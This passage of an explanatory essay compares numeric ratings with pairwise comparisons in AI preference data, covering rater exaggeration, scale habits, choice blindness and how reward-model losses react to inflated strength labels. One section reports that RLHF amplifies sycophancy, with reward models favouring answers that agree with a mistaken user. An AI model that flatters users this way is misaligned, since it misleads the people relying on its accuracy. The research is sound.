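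A direct test would need several groups of raters to judge the same responses. Researchers could tell one group that the developer will average their scores, another that it will take the median, and a third that it won't use the scores for training. More extreme scores in the averaging group would suggest exaggeration rather than differences in how people use the scale. Asking the same raters to work under each rule in turn would require fewer people, but habits formed under one rule might carry over to the next, because people in the ultimatum experiments kept their new habits after the training had ended.

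The researchers could also vary what raters believe about other people's opinions. When scores are averaged, a rater who exaggerates would move her score away from the average she expects from the others, while a rater afraid of standing out would move hers towards it. Telling raters what the others think would therefore help to separate exaggeration from conformity, which can otherwise cancel each other out in the average.

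In the pairwise groups, the researchers could add a third response that nearly everyone considers poor and check whether raters choose it over their favourite's main rival. The prompts would also have to divide opinion, as the wedding toast did.

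## How the formats differ when raters have nothing to gain

An experiment like that would need a baseline, because numeric ratings and pairwise comparisons produce different results even when raters aren't trying to influence the result. Honest people give scores that don't match their choices in comparisons, and some put nearly every score at one end of the scale or the other.

### Scores are noisier than choices

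In theory, scores should be at least as informative as choices, because a choice can be inferred from two scores but not the other way around. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* with seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 workers, who earned a flat 20 cents. Each worker randomly got either a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

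| Task | Error: choices | Error: scores turned into choices | Median time: choices | Median time: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Share of a box that a circle fills | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Frequency of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of an image search result | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
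| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The search and tagline tasks had no right answers, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with one another.

Choices were faster and more accurate than scores in every task. For city distances, the workers' numbers put two distances in the right order barely more often than chance, while workers who picked the longer distance were right 83% of the time. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by mentally scoring each one and checking which score is higher. The argument from information therefore fails, because scoring and choosing involve different judgments.

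The advantage was largest where workers had to answer in unfamiliar units, as when estimating the frequency of a note. It was only two points for judging taglines and five for judging search results, which are matters of opinion and the tasks most like rating AI responses. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for using comparisons in AI training than the average gap suggests.

Fewer errors per answer also don't guarantee better estimates, since each choice reveals so little. Suppose raters give n answers about d items, and the random errors in their scores have a standard deviation of s. The smallest average squared error that any method can guarantee is then

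(d/n) × s².

For comparisons whose random errors have a standard deviation of c, Shah and colleagues prove that the corresponding figure is at most

(d/n) × c² × 5/κ²,

where κ = p(1 − p), and p is the chance that a rater picks the better of two items that are as far apart as items can be.

Both expressions contain d/n, so collecting more answers helps both formats equally. Which format is better depends on how noisy a single answer is. Since κ can't exceed 1/4, the last factor is at least 80, and the proof guarantees that comparisons do better only if scores are at least nine times as noisy. The real threshold may be much lower, because the bound is loose. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. This is harder for subjective tasks, such as judging a condolence note.

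Comparisons can also have too little noise. As p approaches 1, κ approaches 0 and the guarantee becomes useless. The problem is less severe than the proof implies, but a fitted model still can't learn how far apart two options are from raters who always choose the same one.

To see which format worked better, the researchers drew five workers at random from each version of three tasks, estimated the true values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. They stretched both sets of estimates to the same range before calculating the errors. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for city distances, from 0.33 to 0.17, and reduced it from 0.51 to 0.44 for piano notes. Scores had a lower error for spelling mistakes, but the difference was less than 0.01, which is negligible given the variation between draws. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks.

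### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the formats on 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw them in pairs and picked the better one or called a tie. Each item went to four workers, and the main analysis combined the answers of three of them. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

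| | Choices: tie | Choices: response 1 | Choices: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs and named opposite winners for only 14.2%. For the remaining 45.2%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties are easy to produce on a seven-point scale, where two decent responses can both get a 6, while workers comparing responses directly were instructed to use the tie option sparingly.

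Even so, that is a third of the pairs for which both formats named a winner. If the ratings and choices had been unrelated, with the same overall shares of ties and wins, they would still have agreed on 33% of pairs, and the actual figure is not much higher.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to how close the responses were. The ratings were 1.58 points apart on average when both formats produced the same winner, and 1.28 when the winners differed. With close pairs, the result depends on which qualities a person notices, and the format seems to influence that. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that obeyed a long list of rules. Workers who scored each response on its own checked it against the rules, and gave the first response 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2. But two of the three workers who saw both responses preferred the second, and one of them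 found the first "kind of boring in comparison".

The format can change what people pay attention to, apparently without a fixed direction. In the first pair, scoring favored obedience and comparing favored flair. The paper's abstract describes the reverse for another pair, where workers gave the denser response a higher score but chose the more accurate one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that psychologists documented similar reversals in 1971, when people chose one option but rated the rejected one higher.

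The human data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the format, because different people did the scoring and the comparing. Later evidence suggests that differences between people could account for much of it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses from a public dataset by Anthropic. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, even though both groups made the same kind of choice.

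The format matters for language models, at least. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of pairs, with opposite winners in only 9% of pairs. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed on 50%.

In another test, people saw two responses side by side and scored each from 1 to 7. Bansal and colleagues compared these scores with scores for the same responses seen separately, and the implied preferences disagreed on 58% of pairs. Both sets of answers were numbers, so the difference between numbers and choices can't fully explain the disagreement. Seeing an alternative may change how people judge a response, or the scores may be noisy enough to disagree this often. In either case, a mismatch between one person's scores and another's choices is not evidence that anyone exaggerated.

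### Scales, wording and inconsistent raters

Changing only the range of the scale can affect scores too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students to score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students could use fractions on every scale, so a wider scale did not allow finer distinctions. Their tasks included judging how toxic a statement was and how good a summary was.

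The reliability of the students' average score, where 1 would be perfect, hardly changed between scales. It was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100. But averaging 12 people's scores hides a lot of individual variation. The standard formula for converting a panel's reliability into one person's gives about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 respectively. The dip at 0–10 appeared mainly among the six men, so one or two people with unusual habits could have caused it.

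Six language models also scored the items. Agreement between the models' average and the students' average was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853) and lowest on the 0–10 scale (0.805), although 0–10 worked best for one set of open-ended questions. On those questions, agreement between each model's own scores across the three scales averaged 0.74, and was only 0.48 for the worst model, compared with 0.95 when the models judged toxicity. The incentives were the same throughout, so a difference between two datasets that use different scales may have nothing to do with strategy.

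Wording can move an individual's score much further. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a 0 to a reworded version. Nobody who wanted to make an AI system stricter or more permissive would have given both of these extreme scores.

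In the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues measured raters' consistency by comparing how much each person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied overall. The 13-point shift in the abstract is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who judged prompts to be more harmful, and the less consistent half, not the effect of removing inconsistent raters. If both halves gave about the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by half the gap, or six to seven points.

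The 18.6% of majority verdicts that changed come from simulated panels of five raters. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Verdicts from panels that small will sometimes change by chance, so consistency doesn't explain every change.

The consistency measure can also penalize careful raters. Prompts on the same theme aren't equally harmful, so someone who gives the mild ones a 30 and the serious ones a 90 can count as less consistent than someone who gives them all a 90. This makes it even easier for someone who steadily exaggerates to pass a consistency filter.

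### Choices people never made

People may not hold firm preferences between the responses they compare, even though comparisons avoid the problems of a scale. Wu tested this with a method that psychologists had first used with photographs of faces. Each participant compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants the response they had picked on a new page and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice.

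In 91% of the 200 swaps, the participant's explanation didn't mention that anything was wrong. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had picked an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

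The 91% is not an error rate for pairwise comparisons, because ordinary annotation software records the response a rater clicks on and doesn't swap it afterwards. The experiment also tested memory, because the page showed only one response, without its original label or the alternative. Some people may have noticed the swap and said nothing, perhaps because they took it for a glitch. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected at the time but described the trick in a later questionnaire.

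Still, many participants found good reasons to prefer a response they had rejected moments earlier. If their preferences had been strong, they would probably have noticed this more often. A dataset of choices can therefore seem to show strong preferences when raters barely had any, and raters cannot record that in a pairwise comparison.

The result also makes raters' explanations less useful as evidence. A developer who suspects exaggeration might ask a rater why she gave a response a 1. But if people can sincerely defend choices they never made, a convincing explanation doesn't show that the score reflected her opinion when she gave it. Most of the field voters in Karlsruhe said they had voted honestly. Wu's result casts less doubt on their answers, because they were reporting whether they had told the truth, not why they liked a project.

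### Extreme scores without a motive

Raters can give mostly extreme scores even when they have no obvious reason to exaggerate. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask good questions about research papers. In a pilot study, they scored questions from 1 to 5 on how much thought each needed, whether it cited evidence from the paper and whether it dealt with the paper's actual content. After they had done a quarter of the work, more than 85% of the scores were 1s or 5s.

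The raters were the researchers, who weren't paid for the scoring. They also didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each question, so they couldn't easily have favoured either. The students in Milan, who earned money by exaggerating, chose an end of the scale 44.4% of the time when the computer averaged their numbers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because two of the five points on a 1–5 scale are ends, while the students had 21 numbers to choose from. But they show that the share of extreme scores reveals little by itself.

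The criteria probably explain much of the pattern. A question either points to something specific in the paper or it doesn't, so a score of 3 is hard to interpret. After the pilot, Sharma and colleagues switched to scoring each criterion as 0 or 1. The questions also varied widely in quality. In a later evaluation, one weak model's questions met each criterion at most 2% of the time, while human reviewers' questions met each about half the time. An honest rater will often use the ends of the scale if many of the questions belong there.

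Habit also affects scores. The workers who scored responses for Bansal and colleagues often gave the top score of 7, while GPT-3.5 gave it to fewer than 5% of the same responses. Both scored about 80% of responses above the middle of the scale, so they seem to have rated most as fairly good but applied different standards for full marks.

Extreme scores are poor evidence of a motive to exaggerate. Suppose one rater in ten exaggerates and always uses the ends of the scale. If honest raters use the ends 85% of the time, as in the pilot, an extreme score raises the chance that the rater is exaggerating from 10% to only about 12%. If honest raters use the ends 20% of the time, the chance rises to 36%. In either case, an employer who removed everyone with extreme scores would remove mostly honest people.

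### Telling exaggeration from scale use

The most direct test is to vary how raters are told their scores will be combined, for example by mean or by median. Researchers also need a group who believe that nobody will use their scores for training, because raters who just want one response to win can gain by misreporting under either rule.

Such a test needs many people. Suppose 30% of raters would honestly give a contested response an extreme score, and one in ten of the others would do so if they knew the developer was averaging the scores. The share of extreme scores would then rise from 30% to 37%. With one score per person, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, ten times as many as voted under each rule in Rollmann's field experiment. They would also have to check that participants understood the rule, since most people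 in the study by Treiman and colleagues skipped the explanation of how an AI would use their data.

Researchers can learn more from fewer participants by showing people one another's scores, because exaggeration then produces an unusual pattern in the scores. Suppose five people score a response from 0 to 10, the developer averages the scores, and one of the five thinks the response deserves a 6. The table shows what she might report after learning the average of the other four.

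| What she does | Others average 5 | Others average 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports her honest opinion | 6 | 6 |
| Habitually scores high | 8 | 8 |
| Moves halfway towards the group | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Exaggerates to bring the mean to 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Exaggerates to make the response win | 10 | 10 |

The fourth row follows from the formula for the best report under a mean. Someone who exaggerates to reach a target lowers her score when the others' average rises, and no ordinary scoring habit produces this pattern. Researchers could test for it without deceiving anyone by choosing a response that divided earlier raters, then showing some participants the real scores of four who liked it and other participants the real scores of four who didn't.

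But the test can't distinguish a rater who always wants the response to win from one who habitually scores high, since neither reacts to the others' average. Telling them apart requires the group whose scores nobody will use. The experiment also needs a condition that hides the others' scores. Raters seldom see these in ordinary annotation work, and seeing them creates an extra opportunity to exaggerate, so an effect that appears only when they are visible would be weak evidence about that work.

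Researchers can also check a rater's scores against her own choices by having her repeat the same comparison several times, with other tasks in between. Suppose she scores A 10 and B 1. A single choice is not enough to test those scores, because she will pick A whether she strongly prefers it or exaggerated a slight preference. But if she picks B in three out of ten comparisons, she probably doesn't prefer A by nine points. If she picks A every time, her preference could be strong or slight.

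Choices among several responses can reveal differences that scores leave out. Suppose a rater scores responses A, B, C and D as 10, 10, 0 and 0, but her choices consistently rank them in that order. She evidently sees a difference between A and B. She may have given both a 10 because she wants to help both, or because she treats every scale as pass or fail. If she also gives only 0s and 10s to answers to "Why is the sky blue?", where she has nobody to outvote, habit is the simpler explanation.

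Prompts on which nearly everyone agrees can therefore be used to measure how each rater normally uses the scale. Suppose a group of raters gives extreme scores to 30% of responses on uncontroversial prompts, whatever the aggregation rule. On contested prompts, they do so 45% of the time when they believe the scores won't be used and 60% when they believe the developer will average them. The first 15-point increase could reflect stronger feelings about contested subjects. The second looks like exaggeration because it depends on how raters expect the scores to be used.

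Repeating questions would show how much of the remaining variation is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15–20 repeats per person. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. The same raters would also have to give both the scores and the choices. Otherwise, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues, differences between people would look like differences between formats.

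## What each format does to reward models

How much an exaggerated label affects the finished system depends partly on the loss function, a formula that measures how badly the reward model's scores fit the raters' labels. Training adjusts the scores step by step to reduce the loss. The slope of each label's loss, called the gradient, determines how strongly that label changes the scores at each step, so the gradient shows how much influence a rater gains by exaggerating.

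### How hard one label pulls

With numeric ratings, suppose the model gives a response the score r and a rater gives it y. The loss is (r − y)² and its slope is 2(r − y), so the label pulls the score towards y with a force of

2(y − r).

In the wedding toast example, suppose the model gives response A, the one with the joke, a 2.8. If rater 5 reports the 3 she thinks it deserves, she pulls the score up with a force of 0.4. If she reports a 1, she pulls it down with a force of 3.6. The pull grows with the distance between her label and the model's score, limited only by the ends of the scale, and can reach 8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

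A pairwise comparison pulls on the gap between two scores. Write d for A's score minus B's. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a probability of P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). If the rater picks A, the loss is −log P, which equals log(1 + exp(−d)), and its slope is −(1 − P). Her choice therefore widens A's lead with a force of

1 − P.

The pull is the probability that the model gave to the choice she didn't make. It is 0.1 if the model gave her choice a 90% chance, and 0.9 if the model gave it a 10% chance. It never reaches 1, however strongly she feels about the joke.

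Developers who collect graded comparisons have two common ways to use the grade. Let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A scaled loss multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by m, so the pull becomes m(1 − P). A margin loss stays high until A leads by about m. Its formula is log(1 + exp(m − d)), which gives a pull of

1 / (1 + exp(d − m)).

This stays below 1 for every grade, but a higher grade keeps it close to 1 for longer.

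The table compares the pulls of two grades that favour A. To make regression comparable with the other rows, its row applies squared error to the gap, with m as the target. A negative number means that the label narrows A's lead.

| Loss | Scores level, "slightly" | Scores level, "much" | A leads by 4, "slightly" | A leads by 4, "much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 6 | −6 | −2 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
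| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

When the reward model scores A and B equally, labeling A "much better" instead of "slightly better" triples the gradient under squared error and the scaled loss, but increases it by only about 30% under the margin loss. The effect under the margin loss grows with A's lead, and at a lead of 4 a "much better" label produces nearly six times the gradient of a "slightly better" one.

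### When the pulls balance

Raters' labels can push the predicted reward gap in different directions, and training settles where those effects balance. This is the mean of the reported gaps under squared error, and the gap at which the predicted preference probability equals the vote share under the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The margin loss has no such simple formula, but its balance point is easy to find numerically.

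In the toast example, three raters prefer A and two prefer B. The table shows A's final lead if nothing else constrains the two scores.

| What the raters report | Squared error | Plain Bradley–Terry | Scaled | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five say "slightly better" | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| B's two supporters say "much better" | −0.60 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.40 |
| All five say "much better" | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.32 |

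If B's two supporters give strong labels, B wins under squared error and the scaled loss, whether or not those supporters are sincere. Under the margin loss, A's lead shrinks but A still wins. Much like the median, the margin loss resists exaggeration here because a rater far from the current result has about as much influence as one who is even further away. It also does little to help a minority with a sincere objection.

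The last row shows a drawback of the margin loss that isn't apparent from its gradient. If everyone exaggerates, the scaled loss gives the same result as a plain vote, because every weight triples. The margin loss instead turns a three-to-two split into a lead of 2.32, which corresponds to a 91% preference for A under the Bradley–Terry formula. Each rater's gradient starts with a magnitude near 1, so the three raters outweigh the two until the lead is close to the margin.

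An inflated gap matters because training magnifies it. With β at 3, a lead of 0.41 multiplies A's odds by about 3.4, and a lead of 2.32 multiplies them by about 1,000.

Even a bounded pull can do damage if many labels lean the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows this for raters who like answers that agree with the user. If 60% of raters prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, the fitted reward gap is only 0.41. But with β at 10, a system that used to give the agreeable answer half the time will give it 98% of the time.

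The paper also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the system's reply. For roughly 30–40% of these prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the user. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made the system agree more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. The raters behind such a bias may be sincere, but selecting by score has the same effect when raters create the bias on purpose.

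### How developers came to record strength

Paul Christiano and colleagues avoided numeric scores in the 2017 paper that brought comparisons into modern AI training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) attributes this to worries that scores would be noisy, hard to give and inconsistent between people. Those are problems of scale use and effort, and Whitfill and Slocum do not list manipulation as a reason.

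Developers later added strength of preference back as an extra label. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters graded their preferences on four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure, and Meta used the grade to set the margin in the loss. The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner, and a larger margin helped more. It also pushed scores towards two extremes, as expected from a loss that penalizes narrow gaps.

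*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated preference strength from the data and used it to set the margin. Adding the margin alone brought minor gains on pairs with strong preferences, where the gaps were already large, but it helped when applied to all the data.

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains diminished at larger scale. Meta kept collecting the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta treated the top two grades as equal and discarded pairs with the lower two. Under that procedure, a rater who upgrades "slightly better" to "better" gets her preference counted when her honest answer would have been discarded. Exaggeration therefore affects which pairs enter the data even when a developer uses grades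 only as a filter.

### The same responses, rated and compared

Most comparisons between regression and Bradley–Terry training don't separate the effect of the format from that of the data, because different people judged different responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* largely avoids this problem by collecting numeric scores and pairwise preferences for the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

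The two kinds of label agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the graded preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons can therefore distinguish between responses that get the same rating on a five-point scale. Early attempts to train Bradley–Terry models on preferences inferred from the ratings also gave weaker results than training on direct comparisons.

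Wang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better response higher. These are the 2024 results, in percent:

| Loss | Trained from the base model | Started from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 | – |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
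| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from the base model differ by 0.3 points, which would be about nine of the 2,985 items if all counted equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Combining the formats worked better than using either alone. They then extrapolated from the regression model's weights through those of the best combined model, and the resulting model scored 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

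Scaling the loss by raters' stated strength of preference seems to have helped, since it beat the plain loss by 1.2 points. But using the same grades to set a margin brought no overall gain, so it is hard to say that the strength information itself was valuable. Raters are least likely to have picked the wrong winner in pairs they grade "much better", so the scaled loss may have worked by giving more weight to reliable labels.

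The advantage of the scaled loss nearly disappeared in finished systems. Wang and colleagues also used the three Bradley–Terry losses in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, plus or minus about three points. The choice of training algorithm mattered far more. With the same reward model, one reinforcement learning method scored 58.6 and another 85.0.

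The study can't show how well the losses work when raters exaggerate, because averaging the three closest labels had already removed many outlying grades. Wang and colleagues also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero because raters disagreed about the winner. Raters would have the most reason to exaggerate on those pairs. RewardBench can't show this either, since each item has one accepted answer and the score doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

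### More than two levels

Instead of weighting comparisons, a developer can turn each grade into a target probability. Liu and colleagues use a number z from 0 to 1, where 1 means that A is better, 0.5 is a tie and 0.75 might mean "slightly better". The label then pulls A's lead with a force of

z − P.

This pull is never larger than 1, and it reverses when the model becomes more confident than the label. A strong grade still counts for more than a weak one. In the toast example, if "slightly better" counts as 0.75 and "much better" as 1, A leads by 0.20 when all five raters choose "slightly better". If B's two supporters choose "much better" instead, B leads by 0.20.

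Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels make the fitted model less sensitive to chance, provided the average of z equals the share of the population that prefers A. Exaggeration breaks this condition. Suppose 75% of people prefer A. If every rater reports 0.75, the fitted gap is 1.10. If half of them report 1 instead, the average rises to 0.875 and the gap to 1.95. Collecting more labels won't correct this error.

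To test the theory, Liu and colleagues trained two small reward models on simulated labels. A much larger reward model supplied the true probabilities, which they rounded at random to two, three or five levels so that the average stayed correct. On RewardBench, whose prompts differed from the training data, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with two levels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The other model's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with three levels and gained almost nothing from five. On prompts like those in training, the differences were less than one point. The third level, a tie, therefore provided most of the benefit, and it gives raters no room to exaggerate.

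Liu and colleagues also suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. The labels would then be easier to interpret but would no longer measure intensity. If rater 4 hated the joke in the toast but expected most guests to enjoy it, she would have to report that A was slightly better, and a developer looking for serious offence couldn't detect it from her answer.

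The numbers assigned to the grades are guesses in all these methods. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the model learn them instead. It fits a series of thresholds along with the scores, so that a lead between two thresholds corresponds to "slightly better", a lead between the next two to "better", and so on. If a grade covers leads from l to u, the slope of their main loss gives a pull of

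1/(1 + exp(d − u)) + 1/(1 + exp(d − l)) − 1.

This always lies between −1 and 1. For the top grade, u is infinite and the formula reduces to the margin loss, with l as the margin. For lower grades, the label reduces the lead if it grows too large. So the pull from one exaggerated grade can never be stronger than the pull from one ordinary comparison, though it can last longer.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared this method with margin, scaled and target-probability losses on three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Their best version had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations. Each result appears to come from one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

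They report a much larger improvement in the severity of errors. When the reward model got a RewardBench item wrong, it scored the wrong response an average of 3.83 points above the right one with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and 0.50 points above it with the new one. The number of errors fell from 433 to 282. But dividing all of a model's scores by ten would make its errors look a tenth as severe without changing any rankings, and the new method includes a penalty that keeps scores small. The drop in the number of errors is therefore better evidence of improvement than the drop in their severity.

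The grades remained hard to predict. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time.

### Stated strength or agreement between raters

Raters' own reports of how strongly they prefer a response may be too noisy to help much. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ResponseRank* on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses and said whether their preference was slight or clear. Their method sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to put its score gaps in the same order.

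Sorting by the raters' stated strength of preference improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Sorting by how many of the four raters agreed improved accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the final accuracy of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Response time, which psychologists often use as a sign of strong preferences, didn't help.

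Agreement among raters is harder for one person to manipulate than a strength label, because it also depends on other people's votes. But it measures how many people prefer something rather than how strongly they prefer it. If three guests mildly like a joke and one finds it deeply offensive, the pair counts as a fairly strong preference for the joke. A benchmark with agreed answers will reward a method for following the consensus and won't penalize it for ignoring the fourth guest's objection.

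The method for stated strength has the advantage, though, of comparing each rater's labels only with her own. If a rater calls every preference "clear", her labels add no information about strength and count as ordinary comparisons. She can still gain by saving "clear" for the issues she wants to influence and calling her other preferences "slight".

### Random noise is not exaggeration

In one test, Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted their model's training labels by shifting every grade by one level, which they say represents raters who misjudge the strength of their preferences. The model's average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with clean labels.

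However, each shift was equally likely to go up or down, so the errors mostly cancelled out. Exaggerators push their labels in a consistent direction. If every rater exaggerated by about the same amount, the learned thresholds could adapt, at least until too many labels piled up at the top grade. But if only one side of a dispute exaggerated, a single set of thresholds could not correct for it, because the same grade would mean different things on each side.

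Kleine Buening and colleagues use worked examples to show that raters can gain by misreporting, but no published work appears to have trained a language reward model on graded labels from raters who exaggerate. Researchers could simulate this with few resources. They could take a dataset with several raters per pair, keep the pairs on which raters disagreed, and move the grades of some raters on one side to the end of the scale. They could then train a model with each loss and measure how much the score gaps changed on contested prompts. Average benchmark accuracy would be a poor measure, since a method could score well while giving one side of every dispute too much influence.

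### When improvements compete

Whitfill and Slocum prove that a developer can't always find the best model from comparisons alone, even with a single, fixed set of preferences. The case for collecting preference intensity therefore doesn't depend on disagreement between people.

Suppose two models respond differently to only two prompts, one asking for the safe dose of a medicine and the other for a birthday poem. Model 1 gives the correct dose but writes a dull poem. Model 2 makes a dangerous mistake about the dose but writes a charming poem. A developer building a health app would choose model 1, while one building a greeting-card app, whose users hardly ever ask about medicine, might choose model 2. Yet both developers prefer the correct dose and the charming poem, so they would give the same answers if asked to compare the responses to each prompt. Any training method that uses only those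 answers must pick the same model for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them.

The argument depends on a trade-off between the two tasks. If a third model gave the correct dose and also wrote the charming poem, comparisons would be enough to identify it as the best. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that such trade-offs occur in training. They followed 100 test examples during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell.

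To measure intensity, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 answers, some of which valued the improvement relative to a standard one instead of in money. Raters reported that giving an amount took only 6–10% longer than making a plain choice. The researchers then trained models with squared error, so that the gap between two responses' scores would match the stated amount.

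Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on three prompts, few enough for a rater to say which model she preferred overall. Training on her stated amounts favoured that model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. A larger experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full set of real judgments:

| Measure | DPO | Training on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
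| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This pattern fits the theory. The new method was hardly better at predicting choices overall, but it did better on the pairs that raters cared about most and somewhat worse on style. Both methods were close to chance when every pair counted equally. The results also changed a lot with a setting that controls how far training can move the model. At a lower value, the first row became 50.0% against 65.0%, and at a higher one both methods scored 34.0%. The experiment with three prompts is more convincing because the raters supplied the standard of success.

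In a third experiment, a reward model supplied the preferences, and training on its exact score differences produced about 50% more reward than training on its choices alone. This shows how useful preference intensity can be when it is measured perfectly, but human reports of it are always imperfect.

### What changes when raters compete

Whitfill and Slocum say they aim to satisfy the developer's preferences, not to combine those of different people. Their raters had no obvious reason to exaggerate. They earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another, and only one rater judged each pair in the training data. The experiments therefore support the claim that honest reports of intensity improve training, but don't test whether reports stay honest when raters want different things.

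Their method would be especially vulnerable if raters did compete, because squared error doesn't limit how far one extreme answer can move the result, and hypothetical payments have no maximum. If four people would each pay $1 for response B, and a fifth claims she would pay $50 for A, knowing she won't have to, the mean puts A ahead by $9.20.

A rater could also gain by exaggerating when no two raters judge the same pair. The stated amounts are meant to show which prompts matter most for training, so a rater who inflates hers shifts training toward the prompts she judged and away from everyone else's. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, but as with rescaled ratings, a rater could still gain by inflating only a few.

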